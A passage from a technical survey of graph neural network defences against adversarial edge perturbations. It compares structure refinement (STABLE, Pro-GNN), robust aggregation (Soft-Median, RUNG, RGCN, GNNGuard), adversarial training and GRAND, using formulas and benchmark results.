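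Li and colleagues adjusted the methods' thresholds so that each method deleted roughly 1,000 edges from an attacked Cora graph, which made the comparison fair. They class both GNNGuard and Jaccard filtering as feature-based methods, because GNNGuard scores each edge by the cosine similarity of its two nodes' raw features and turns the score into a probability of pruning the edge.

| Method | Edges deleted | False | Genuine | Share false |
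|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering | 1,008 | 447 | 561 | 44% |
| GNNGuard | 1,082 | 482 | 600 | 45% |
| STABLE | 1,035 | 601 | 434 | 58% |

STABLE is clearly more precise, but more than 40% of the edges it deletes are still genuine. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) identifies this loss of true structure as the main limit on STABLE's robustness. Strict pruning leaves a graph that is mostly clean but has too few edges. The paper proposes adding edges based on the nodes' likely classes, feature similarity and closeness in the graph.

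Averaging also has a drawback, because a false edge makes its own endpoints look alike. Take two unrelated papers with no words in common, each with three true neighbours whose words match its own. A false edge between the papers raises the cosine similarity of their averaged features from 0 to $8/17$, or about 0.47, well above STABLE's threshold of 0.2. *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense Against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* reports this effect in attacked graphs and likewise recommends learning the representations from cleaner graphs. The effect explains why STABLE needs its rough filter. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, removing this filter hurt performance most. STABLE therefore builds on Jaccard filtering more than it replaces it, except on Polblogs, which has no word features, so the method makes its views by random changes.

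STABLE also changes the classifier. An ordinary GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links, but on Cora nearly half of Metattack's false edges joined two nodes whose degrees summed to less than 5. Li and colleagues reversed the weighting and made each node rely more on its own features. With 20% of edges changed, these changes alone raised a GCN's accuracy on the unrefined graph from 60.3% to 69.6%, while the full method reached 77.8%. The refined graph also helps, since accuracy stayed between roughly 74% and 78% when they varied the degree weighting inside STABLE, even at the ordinary GCN's setting.

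### Recent structure learning under attack

Newer methods use outside knowledge or prepare for stronger attacks. *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (2025) describes a method that refines the graph with a large language model, then learns representations by contrasting two views of it. Unlike STABLE, it uses labels in the contrastive step. It also injects attacks while training the final classifier. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests a learned purification method, ProGAP, with 25% and 50% of edges changed. ProGAP had the highest accuracy in 22 of 28 attacked settings, which covered Metattack, GraD, and heuristic attacks. It also made linked nodes more similar in both their features and learned representations.

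Making linked nodes more similar improves the graph only if the clean graph was homophilous. Pro-GNN's smoothness term penalizes edges between dissimilar nodes and STABLE's pruning removes them, but such edges are normal in graphs such as Chameleon and Squirrel. *Refining Latent Homophilic Structures over Heterophilic Graphs for Robust Graph Convolution Networks* (2023) proposes learning a second graph in which similar nodes link to each other. At each round, the method mixes in a fraction of the original adjacency matrix to keep the learned graph from drifting too far from the observed one.

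### What these methods assume about the attacker

Pro-GNN and STABLE are defences against poisoning. Pro-GNN learns a weight for each pair of nodes in one particular graph, so after an evasion attack the defender has to learn the graph again. Li and colleagues, who proposed STABLE, assume a grey-box attacker, who does not know the defence. They consider learning without labels fairly reliable because the attack does not directly target its training objective, but an attacker who knew about STABLE could target that objective.

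Jin and colleagues state that the attacker leaves the features unchanged, which matches most published attacks. If the attacker also rewrites features, the smoothness term will favour any false edges that match the new features, and STABLE's rough filter and encoder will rely on the same misleading features.

Both methods also need correct labels. A false label distorts both the graph and the classifier in Pro-GNN, but only the classifier in STABLE. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who change the training labels. When the LafAK attack poisoned 30% of the labels in Cora-ML, this defence did about 20% better than ordinary training and two earlier defences on two GNN architectures.

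Finally, the defender can recover a clean graph only if enough of the true structure survives the attack. Jin and colleagues checked this by comparing Pro-GNN with a GCN that had no edges, which amounts to an MLP, after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | Undefended GCN | No edges | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 56.9% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Polblogs | 49.2% | 51.8% | 63.2% |
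| PubMed | 75.5% | 84.1% | 86.9% |

Using the edges still helped Pro-GNN on every one of these damaged graphs. On PubMed, though, it learned a weight for each of about 194 million pairs of nodes and scored less than three points higher than a method that ignores the edges.

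## Encoders that give suspicious neighbours less weight

Pro-GNN and STABLE try to recover a clean graph, while other learned defences keep the attacked graph and change how each layer combines a node's neighbours. A GCN weights neighbours by degree alone, so a false neighbour counts as much as a true one with the same number of links. Soft-Median, RUNG, RGCN and GNNGuard give less weight to neighbours that look suspicious by some measure. These four methods can run on much larger graphs than Pro-GNN because they compute weights only for edges in the graph, whereas Pro-GNN needs a weight for every pair of nodes.

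### One false number among five

Suppose a paper and its four neighbours have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean and the median are both 0.5. The attacker then replaces the 0.8 with a false value.

| False value | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| −8 | −1.26 | 0.4 |
| −800 | −159.66 | 0.4 |

Changing one of five numbers by $x$ changes their mean by $x/5$, so an attacker can move the mean any distance with a single false value. The median is the middle number, so once a false value is below it, lowering that value further doesn't change the median. With two false values of −800, the median is 0.2, which is still a true score, but with three it is −800.

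The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of values an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For $n$ numbers, it is $1/n$ for the mean and $\frac1n\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\rfloor$ for the median. In this example, the median's breakdown point is 3/5.

A high breakdown point doesn't make a classifier secure, though. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) points out that the measure concerns outliers of unlimited size, which false edges cannot produce. The attacker also doesn't need to move the result far. If the clean scores were −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, replacing the 0.6 with −0.8 would change the label by moving the median only from 0.1 to −0.1.

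### Soft-Median: weights that fall with distance from the median

In a GNN, each neighbour has a vector instead of a single score. The natural extension is the dimension-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* reports that a differentiable version was too slow to use in every layer. It proposes the Soft Medoid, a smooth version of the medoid, which is the input vector with the smallest total distance to the others. This requires the distance between every pair of neighbours, or 499,500 distances for a node with 1,000 neighbours.

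Soft-Median, from *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, needs just one distance per neighbour. It computes the dimension-wise median $\bar{x}$ and then a weighted average in which vector $x_v$ has the weight

$$s_v=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert\bar{x}-x_v\rVert/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_u\exp\left(-\lVert\bar{x}-x_u\rVert/(T\sqrt{d})\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall. The result approaches the vector nearest the median as $T$ approaches 0, and the ordinary mean as $T$ grows. In a GCN, the layer multiplies these weights by the usual edge weights and rescales them. The rule has no trainable parameters, and the defender chooses $T$ by trying several values.

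In the example with five numbers and $T=1$, a false value of −0.8 gets about 8% of the weight and pulls the result down to 0.33. A false value of −8 gets almost no weight, so the result is 0.43. A moderately different neighbour can distort the result more than an extreme one, and an attacker who knows the rule can exploit this.

For any finite $T$, Soft-Median has the same breakdown point as the median. In one test, however, a PGD attack with a budget of 25% of the edges shifted the combined vectors only about 20% less with Soft-Median than with a GCN's weighted sum.

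Soft-Median's main practical advantage is that it needs few computing resources. When the number of dimensions is small, the computation grows linearly with the number of neighbours. Soft-Median has also been used in PPRGo, a GNN that replaces several rounds of averaging with one weighted sum over the nodes most relevant to each node. This version ran on a graph of 111 million nodes with 11 gigabytes of memory.

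### RUNG: limiting the pull of distant neighbours

Soft-Median does badly when a node has many false neighbours, even if they are not a majority. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces this to a bias Soft-Median shares with two other robust GNNs, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN.

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, while the median minimises the sum of unsquared distances. Hou and colleagues show that a GCN's averaging corresponds to minimising squared distances, while the three robust models approximately minimise unsquared ones. The slope of each penalty determines how strongly a neighbour pulls on the result.

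| Distance to the neighbour | Pull, squared distance | Pull, plain distance | Pull, RUNG with $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

With plain distances, a distant neighbour has no more influence than a near one, but it always has some, and the influence of several false neighbours adds up. In the earlier example, one false value moved the median from 0.5 to 0.4, and two moved it to 0.2.

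RUNG uses a penalty from statistics, the minimax concave penalty, which stops growing at a distance $\gamma$:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

For the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.8, with $\gamma=1$, the total penalty is smallest at 0.5, the clean median, because the false value is too far away to have any influence there.

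An MLP first turns each node's features into a vector $f_i^{(0)}$. RUNG then looks for vectors $f_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\left\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\right\rVert^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\left\lVert\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. The first sum draws linked nodes together, and the second keeps each node close to its own MLP output. Each layer performs one step of the minimisation:

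$$f_i^{(k+1)}=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,f_j^{(k)}/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j w_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},\qquad w_{ij}=\max\left(0,\frac{1}{y_{ij}}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

Both sums run over the neighbours of $i$, and each layer recomputes the weights $w_{ij}$ from the current vectors. With $\gamma=2$, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has weight 1.5, one at distance 1 has weight 0.5, and one at distance 2 or more has weight 0. Hou and colleagues prove that a step of this form never increases the objective. The defender also doesn't need to choose a step size.

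If every neighbour is too far away, the formula reduces to $f_i^{(k+1)}=f_i^{(0)}$, and the node keeps the MLP's prediction. This probably explains why RUNG's accuracy on Cora-ML stays close to an MLP's even under heavy adaptive attacks.

Training adjusts only the MLP. The defender sets $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the number of layers, which was ten in the experiments. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more false edges but can slightly lower clean accuracy. Hou and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best robustness while lowering clean accuracy by less than 1%, so a defender who follows this procedure has to run attacks to tune the model. Time and memory use grow linearly with the size of the graph, although Hou and colleagues acknowledge that RUNG could be more efficient.

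Calling the result "unbiased" is too strong, because a false neighbour closer than $\gamma$ still biases it. When Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG with full knowledge of the defence, the attacker's edges shifted towards pairs of nodes with small differences. They regard these edges as less harmful, which seems right for most nodes, but even a small bias may be enough to misclassify a node near the boundary between two classes.

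RUNG's estimator also needs true points to be in the majority. In a simulation, Hou and colleagues drew true points around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8). As outliers rose from 15% to 30% and then 45% of the data, RUNG's estimate stayed near the true centre, while the estimate based on plain distances drifted further away. Once outliers exceeded half, RUNG's estimate moved to their centre instead. The simulation had no equivalent of the $\lambda$ term, which gives RUNG some protection when outliers are in the majority.

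### RGCN: nodes as distributions

*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced RGCN, an earlier design that gives a neighbour less weight when its representation is more uncertain. RGCN's hidden layers represent each node by a Gaussian distribution with a mean vector $\mu$ and a variance vector $\sigma$. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues expected attacks to make a node's surroundings look abnormal and so increase its variance.

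A layer computes

$$\alpha_j=\exp(-\kappa\sigma_j),$$

$$\mu_i'=\phi\left(\sum_{j}\frac{\mu_j\odot\alpha_j}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}}\,W_\mu\right),\qquad \sigma_i'=\phi\left(\sum_{j}\frac{\sigma_j\odot\alpha_j\odot\alpha_j}{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}\,W_\sigma\right).$$

The sums run over node $i$ and its neighbours, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The variance formula multiplies by $\alpha_j$ twice because multiplying a random number by $\alpha$ multiplies its variance by $\alpha^2$. With $\kappa=1$, a variance of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.82, and a variance of 3 gives 0.05.

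To make a prediction, RGCN draws a vector from each node's final distribution and applies a softmax. Training adjusts $W_\mu$ and $W_\sigma$ to minimise the classification loss plus two penalties. One penalty keeps the first layer's distributions close to a standard normal, and the other limits the size of that layer's weights. The defender sets $\kappa$ and the strength of the penalties. The amount of computation grows linearly with the numbers of nodes and edges, and RGCN uses two vectors per node.

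The main weakness is that $\alpha_j$ depends only on the neighbour $j$, so RGCN never compares the two ends of an edge. Apart from the scaling by degree, a typical theory paper has the same weight when it cites a neural-networks paper as when it cites another theory paper. RGCN also computes the first set of variances from each node's own features, before any averaging over edges. (Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the reference code differs slightly from the published formulas, but this is true of both.) A false neighbour with ordinary words can therefore receive a normal weight.

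This rule may keep damage from spreading beyond an attacked node, but it does less to protect the node itself. Zhang and Zitnik (2020) saw this in *GNNGuard* when they attacked RGCN with Nettack. In direct attacks on Cora, RGCN classified 21.5% of the targets correctly, compared with 25.0% for an undefended GCN. When Nettack could change only the edges of the target's neighbours, RGCN reached 60.5%, compared with 52.5% for GIN, another undefended GNN.

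Zhu and colleagues found that variances rose as Nettack made more changes, but the average variances they plotted all lie between about 0.14 and 0.26. With $\kappa=1$, the value they used, the weight falls only from 0.87 to 0.77 across that range, although changes in single dimensions may be larger. When they added random edges to Cora, the variance-based weights improved accuracy, and the benefit grew with the number of added edges. Setting $\kappa$ too high lowered accuracy, probably because it also blocked true neighbours.

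### GNNGuard: testing similarity in every layer

GNNGuard compares the two ends of each edge, as Jaccard filtering does. Zhang and Zitnik designed it as an addition to existing GNNs. In layer $k$, it computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}^k$ of the nodes' current representations $h_u^k$ and $h_v^k$, then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv}^k=\frac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}^k}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1}\quad(v\ne u),\qquad \alpha_{uu}^k=\frac{1}{N_u+1}.$$

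The sum runs over the neighbours of $u$, and $N_u$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is nonzero. In the earlier Jaccard example, the true neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the target, and the two false neighbours have similarities of 0.25 and 0. The table compares the weights in a simple average, ignoring a GCN's scaling by degree.

| Rule | Target itself | True neighbour | False, one shared word | False, no shared words |
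|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Jaccard filtering, $\tau=0$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| GNNGuard, first layer, before pruning | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

Jaccard filtering can only keep an edge or delete it, so the false neighbour with one shared word counts as much as the true one. GNNGuard gives the false neighbour a third of the true neighbour's weight.

GNNGuard then prunes edges. Each edge has two weights, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, because the nodes at its ends have different neighbourhoods. A small trainable function combines them into a number between 0 and 1, and GNNGuard removes the edge if the number is below a threshold $P_0$ set by the defender. A hard cutoff has no useful gradient, so ordinary training can adjust the function only through a smooth substitute for the cutoff.

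Pruning many edges at once can make training unstable, so each layer keeps part of the previous layer's weights:

$$\omega_{uv}^k=\beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^k,$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ is the weight after pruning and $\beta$ is a trainable number between 0 and 1. (In the first layer, $\beta$ is 0.) With $\beta=0.5$, an edge that had a weight of 1/6 in the first layer and that GNNGuard prunes in the second still has a weight of 1/12 there. On ogbn-arxiv under direct Nettack attacks, a GCN's accuracy was 23.5% without GNNGuard and 42.5% with it. The figure was 35.0% without pruning and 40.5% without memory, so pruning contributed more.

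GNNGuard computes one similarity per edge in every layer, so it needs the same order of computation as the GNN it protects. Jaccard filtering needs even less because it scores each edge only once.

GNNGuard and Jaccard filtering are more alike than their descriptions suggest. GNNGuard's first layer compares nodes by their raw features, the same information that Jaccard filtering uses. With binary features, this layer also gives zero weight to exactly the edges that Jaccard filtering deletes at a threshold of 0. Only later layers compare learned representations, so in a two-layer GNN, half of GNNGuard's tests use raw features. This partly supports the earlier decision by Li and colleagues to class GNNGuard with Jaccard filtering as a feature-based method.

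The later tests can draw on the neighbourhood and the training labels, which Jaccard filtering does not use. But they also rely on representations that the attack may have distorted, since averaging over a false edge makes the two nodes it connects look more alike. GNNGuard limits this effect by giving a false neighbour with no shared words zero weight in the first layer. A false neighbour with a few shared words keeps some weight, and may then look more similar in the second layer than in the first.

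GNNGuard also runs its tests whenever the model makes a prediction, so a graph altered after training is checked automatically. A defender who uses Jaccard filtering has to filter the new graph separately. This difference matters little for poisoning attacks, the kind Zhang and Zitnik had in mind.

In their experiments, GNNGuard's advantage over Jaccard filtering depended heavily on the attack. On Cora under direct Nettack attacks, a GCN reached 70.5% accuracy with GNNGuard and 52.5% with Jaccard filtering. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, GIN reached 72.2% with GNNGuard and 70.2% with Jaccard filtering. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack poisoning with one changed edge misled GNNGuard on about 7% of Cora targets, compared with 33% for a GCN.

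GNNGuard normally relies on homophily, but the defender can change the measure of similarity. Zhang and Zitnik built artificial graphs in which a node's label depended on its position in a shape, not on its neighbours' labels. They then measured similarity by comparing counts of the small link patterns around each node instead of the nodes' representations. Under Nettack, this raised GIN's accuracy from 45.0% to 77.5%. But they knew that these counts determined the labels, and a defender of a real heterophilous graph may not know what true neighbours have in common.

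### Where filters and encoders overlap

A GCN trained after Jaccard filtering is mathematically the same as a GCN that multiplies each edge by 0 or 1 in every layer and computes degrees from the remaining edges. Any filter that only deletes edges could therefore be part of the encoder. Conversely, much of the defence in these encoders consists of rules that training doesn't change.

| Method | What training adjusts | What the defender fixes |
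|---|---|---|
| Jaccard filtering + GCN | GCN weights | Jaccard score, threshold |
| Soft-Median | GNN weights | distance rule, temperature |
| RUNG | MLP weights | penalty, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, number of layers |
| RGCN | weights for means and variances | exponential rule, $\kappa$, strength of penalties |
| GNNGuard | GNN weights, pruning function, $\beta$ | similarity measure, pruning threshold |

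Soft-Median and RUNG combine neighbours using fixed rules, but they count as learned encoders because training determines the vectors those rules compare. RUNG resembles a similarity filter that compares an MLP's outputs instead of word lists and repeats the test ten times. The MLP has learned from labels which words matter, so its outputs can separate two papers that share words but cover different topics.

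The families therefore differ mainly in the information available to the test, and less in the kind of rule. A learned test can be more discriminating than a test of raw features, but it can also give wrong results when there are few labels or the training graph is poisoned.

### Few neighbours, and deleted ones

These encoders rely on false neighbours being a minority or looking unusual. Soft-Median mostly needs them to be a minority. GNNGuard needs them to differ from the target node, and RGCN needs them to have high variance. RUNG benefits both when false neighbours are a minority and when they look unusual.

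An attacker can more easily outnumber the true values at a node with few neighbours. If a node has $d$ true neighbours, the layer combines $d+1$ true values, including the node's own. The attacker can break an ordinary median by adding $d+1$ false neighbours, which means two for a paper with one neighbour and 21 for a paper with twenty. Papers in Cora have only about four neighbours on average. A local budget of 100% of the target's degree leaves the attacker one edge short, but any larger budget can be enough.

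Even these counts can overstate how many false neighbours an attacker needs, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose a paper has four true neighbours with nine links each, and the attacker connects it to papers that previously had one link each. If the median uses the GCN's weights, three false neighbours are enough to hold more than half of the total weight. Without those weights, the attacker would need five.

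Similarity-based rules also have trouble with nodes that have few neighbours. GNNGuard weights each neighbour relative to the rest of the neighbourhood. If the attacker replaces a paper's only true link with a false one, any nonzero similarity gives the false neighbour a weight of 1/2 before pruning. The pruning step starts from the same relative weights.

RUNG has a different problem. It divides each node's vector by the square root of the node's degree before comparing vectors. Suppose two papers have identical vectors of length 4, but one has a single link and the other has 16. Their scaled vectors have lengths 4 and 1, so the distance between them is 3. With $\gamma=2$, RUNG would ignore this edge unless training produced shorter vectors. It would then classify the paper with one link using only that paper's own words.

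Zhu and colleagues tested RGCN against targeted attacks only on nodes with more than ten neighbours, but attackers have good reason to choose less connected nodes, as Metattack often did on Cora.

These encoders also rely on edge deletions doing limited harm. They only reweight existing edges, so none of them can restore a missing one. When an encoder takes a median, deleting a true edge brings the attacker as close to a majority as adding a false one. For example, a paper with three neighbours has four true values, counting its own. The attacker can produce an equal number of true and false values by adding four false edges, or by deleting two true edges and adding two false ones. Both attacks take four changes, but the second leaves the paper with only one true neighbour and its own words.

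## Robustness through the training objective

A defender can change the training objective without changing the graph or the aggregation rule. The methods in this section train an ordinary or lightly modified encoder with an objective that favours stable predictions when edges or features change. Adversarial training does this most directly, since the defender attacks the model during training and fits it to the attacked graphs.

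### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the loss on one graph. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst graph within a budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \sum_{v\ \text{labelled}}\ell\left(f_\theta(A',X)_v,\,c_v\right).$$

The symbols are the same as in the poisoning problem, and $\ell$ is the loss for one node $v$ with label $c_v$. In the poisoning problem, the defender trains on a graph that the attacker has already chosen. Here the attacker chooses the graph after the defender has set the weights, and picks one that gives those weights a high loss, so this is an evasion attack.

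Neither problem has a practical exact solution, so the defender alternates between attacking and training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, start with ten rounds on the clean graph and then attack the current model in every round. One of their attacks is PR-BCD. During its search, a pair of nodes with flip probability $P_{uv}$ has an edge of weight

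$$A_{uv}+(1-2A_{uv})P_{uv}.$$

A flip probability of 0.3 gives an absent edge a weight of 0.3 and lowers an existing edge's weight from 1 to 0.7. PR-BCD takes 20 projected gradient steps on these probabilities while holding the model's parameters fixed, then samples a graph in which every edge is either present or absent.

The defender then takes one gradient step on the model's weights to lower the loss on that graph. The next round starts again from the clean graph, because the new weights have different weak points. After each update, Gosch and colleagues also attack the validation nodes, and keep the weights with the lowest validation loss under attack.

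### When the test nodes are visible

Xu and colleagues, who adapted PGD to graphs, reported that adversarial training made GNNs more robust. Gosch and colleagues argue that most of this gain came from the test setting.

In the transductive setting, the defender has the whole clean graph at training time, including the test nodes. If the attack comes only after training, the defender can store the clean graph and use it instead of any graph that arrives later. The predictions then never change, whatever the attacker's budget, and clean accuracy stays the same. Gosch and colleagues prove that combining this method with the best ordinary classifier is an optimal solution to the min-max problem, provided the attacker is allowed to leave the graph unchanged. But the method would be worthless against real attacks, because a defender with a trusted copy of an unchanging graph has no reason to accept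 another version.

Many earlier models used self-training, which can have a similar effect to storing the graph. The defender trains an ordinary GNN, uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes, and trains a new model on all the nodes. In the transductive setting, the pseudo-labels cover the test nodes and come from the clean graph. When Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training for a GCN on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the robustness, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust.

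They then pushed the effect to its limit with GPRGNN, which applies an MLP to each node's features and learns a coefficient $\gamma_k$ for information from $k$ steps away:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\hat{A}^kH\right),$$

where $H$ is the MLP's output. They trained it on Cora with pseudo-labels and a budget equal to the number of edges. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after PGD had used the same enormous budget. The model had learned to behave like an MLP that remembers the pseudo-label belonging to each paper's words. Kipf and Welling's MLP, which had no pseudo-labels, reached only 55.1% on Cora, so the words alone are unlikely to explain such a score (although the data splits differ).

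Gosch and colleagues therefore use the inductive setting, in which the training graph leaves out the validation and test nodes. The defender adds these nodes and their edges only after training, and the attacker then changes the enlarged graph. Memorised pseudo-labels don't help to classify nodes that were absent from training. The objection about memorisation doesn't apply to poisoning tests, because the defender never has the clean graph and so cannot memorise it.

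### The measured gains

In the inductive experiments, Gosch and colleagues labelled 20 training nodes per class, held out 10% of all nodes for testing, and kept most of the rest as unlabelled training nodes. The table gives accuracy under an adaptive PR-BCD attack with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges. Each column after the second adds one technique to the column before it.

| Graph | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN, self-training | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
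|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 38.0% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Cora | 44.1% | 52.0% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 38.0% | 46.6% | 54.9% | 69.0% |
| PubMed | 39.3% | 42.7% | 50.8% | 68.8% |

The full method gains 22 to 31 points over a GCN, and its clean accuracy is at least as high on all four graphs. Adversarial training adds only 5.5 points on Cora and 6.7 on Citeseer, less than self-training does, but it adds 14.1 on Cora-ML and 18.0 on PubMed.

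The effect of adversarial training also depends on the architecture. For a GCN that already used self-training, adding adversarial training changed accuracy under the same attack by between −1.7 and +2.4 points. A GCN has no coefficients for adjusting how much weight it gives a node's neighbours, and Gosch and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts at adversarial training achieved so little.

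They also report that their method beats a Soft-Median model by about 12 to 14 points on the three graphs where they compared them. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the Soft-Median model had no self-training. GPRGNN with self-training alone beat it by five points on Citeseer and six on Cora, and came within a point of it on Cora-ML.

On PubMed, the fully trained model's 68.8% is far above the GCN's 39.3%, but Kipf and Welling's MLP, which ignores the edges, reached 71.4% with the same number of labels per class. The splits differ, so the order could change in a direct test, but the defended model may be no better at this budget than a model that ignores the edges.

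On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph where Jaccard filtering would delete legitimate edges, the same attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 41.9% to 6.9%. An adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy fell from 38.4% to 28.9%, though the 28.9% has a standard error of 9.1 points. Adversarial training doesn't require linked nodes to be similar, so it can work on heterophilous graphs if the model is flexible enough.

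The results on ogbn-arxiv are much weaker. All of its training nodes have labels, so self-training adds nothing. Under PR-BCD with a 10% budget, ordinary GPRGNN reached 50.3%, and the two adversarially trained versions reached 48.4% and 44.4%. Against small attacks or attacks with a limit per node, they did better only in some cases, and by at most one or two points. Training was still practical, with each round taking about ten seconds and less than 20 gigabytes of memory.

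### Which attacks to train against

PR-BCD limits the total number of changes but not the number at any one node. It can therefore give a paper more false neighbours than true ones, and training against such attacks can teach a model to stop using the graph. In the GPRGNN models that Gosch and colleagues trained this way, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large and the coefficients for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Because a step along an edge and a step back return to the starting node, these models relied mostly on each paper's own words.

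LR-BCD, an alternative attack, limits the changes at each node as well as the total, usually to half the node's degree, rounded down. It sorts the proposed edge flips by value and accepts each one only if the overall budget and the budgets of both endpoints allow it. Models trained against LR-BCD kept using the neighbourhood.

The cap makes the test more realistic but also easier. Under this formula, the attacker has no budget to alter a paper with one neighbour and can make only one change to a paper with two or three. Yet Metattack often chose these nodes on Cora. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule for setting the cap and leave the choice to experts in each application.

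The choice of training attack affects the results, though not drastically. With a 25% budget on Citeseer, the model trained against LR-BCD reached 70.1% under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD. The model trained against PR-BCD reached 68.5% under LR-BCD and 64.3% under PR-BCD.

Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee that no attack of a given size can change a prediction. They took a majority vote of the model's predictions on 100,000 random versions of the graph, dropping each edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01. The margin of the vote gives the guarantee, with a small statistical chance of error. On Citeseer, the vote was both correct and certified against any three added edges for 1.7% of nodes with a GCN, 44.1% with ordinary GPRGNN and 69.1% with GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD.

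An attack gives an upper bound on robustness and a certificate gives a lower bound. The certificate covers the model's vote over randomly perturbed graphs, not the model on its own, and the random noise favours models that make little use of edges. A Citeseer paper has fewer than four neighbours on average, and the noise adds about 21 random ones. Even before certification, the GCN's vote classified only 38.3% of nodes correctly.

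### GRAND: random dropping and consistent predictions

*Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the graph random neural network (GRAND), which makes random changes rather than searching for damaging ones as adversarial training does. GRAND's main purpose was to improve accuracy with few labels, and robustness was a secondary aim.

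In each round of training, GRAND creates $S$ altered copies of the feature matrix. For each copy, it erases each node's entire feature vector with probability $\delta$ and divides the remaining vectors by $1-\delta$, so that the average over many copies equals the original. Feng and colleagues call this DropNode. GRAND then spreads the altered features $\tilde{X}$ over the graph,

$$\bar{X}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat{A}^k\tilde{X},$$

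which averages what each node receives from 0, 1, 2 and up to $K$ rounds of propagation. If a paper has lost its own words, related neighbours can partly replace them. An MLP predicts the classes from each copy of $\bar{X}$.

The training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$. The first term is the classification loss on labelled nodes, averaged over the copies. The second is a consistency loss, which needs no labels:

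$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i\left\lVert \bar{Z}'_i-Z_i^{(s)}\right\rVert^2.$$

$Z_i^{(s)}$ is the prediction for node $i$ from copy $s$, and $\bar{Z}'_i$ is a sharpened average of the node's predictions. To sharpen the average, GRAND raises each probability to the power $1/T$, with $T$ at most 1, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, two copies might give a paper the probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.6, 0.4), and sharpening with $T=0.5$ gives about (0.69, 0.31). The loss pulls both predictions towards this target, so training favors confident predictions that agree across copies.

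In a simplified model with two classes, Feng and colleagues show that the consistency loss acts roughly as a penalty on the variance that DropNode causes. Suppose a paper's score is the average of $n$ equally weighted nodes that each have a score of $s$. The variance is then

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$ and $s=1$, it is 0.5 for two nodes and 0.1 for ten. The penalty is greatest when the paper's predicted probability is near 0.5, so training discourages uncertain predictions that depend on a few influential neighbours, a dependence that attackers exploit when they add false edges.

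This protection is indirect, however. DropNode is as likely to remove a true neighbour as a false one, and GRAND drops no nodes at prediction time, so every false neighbour contributes to the final predictions. Feng and colleagues also note that GRAND may fail on graphs with little homophily, because neighbours with different features cannot substitute for a node.

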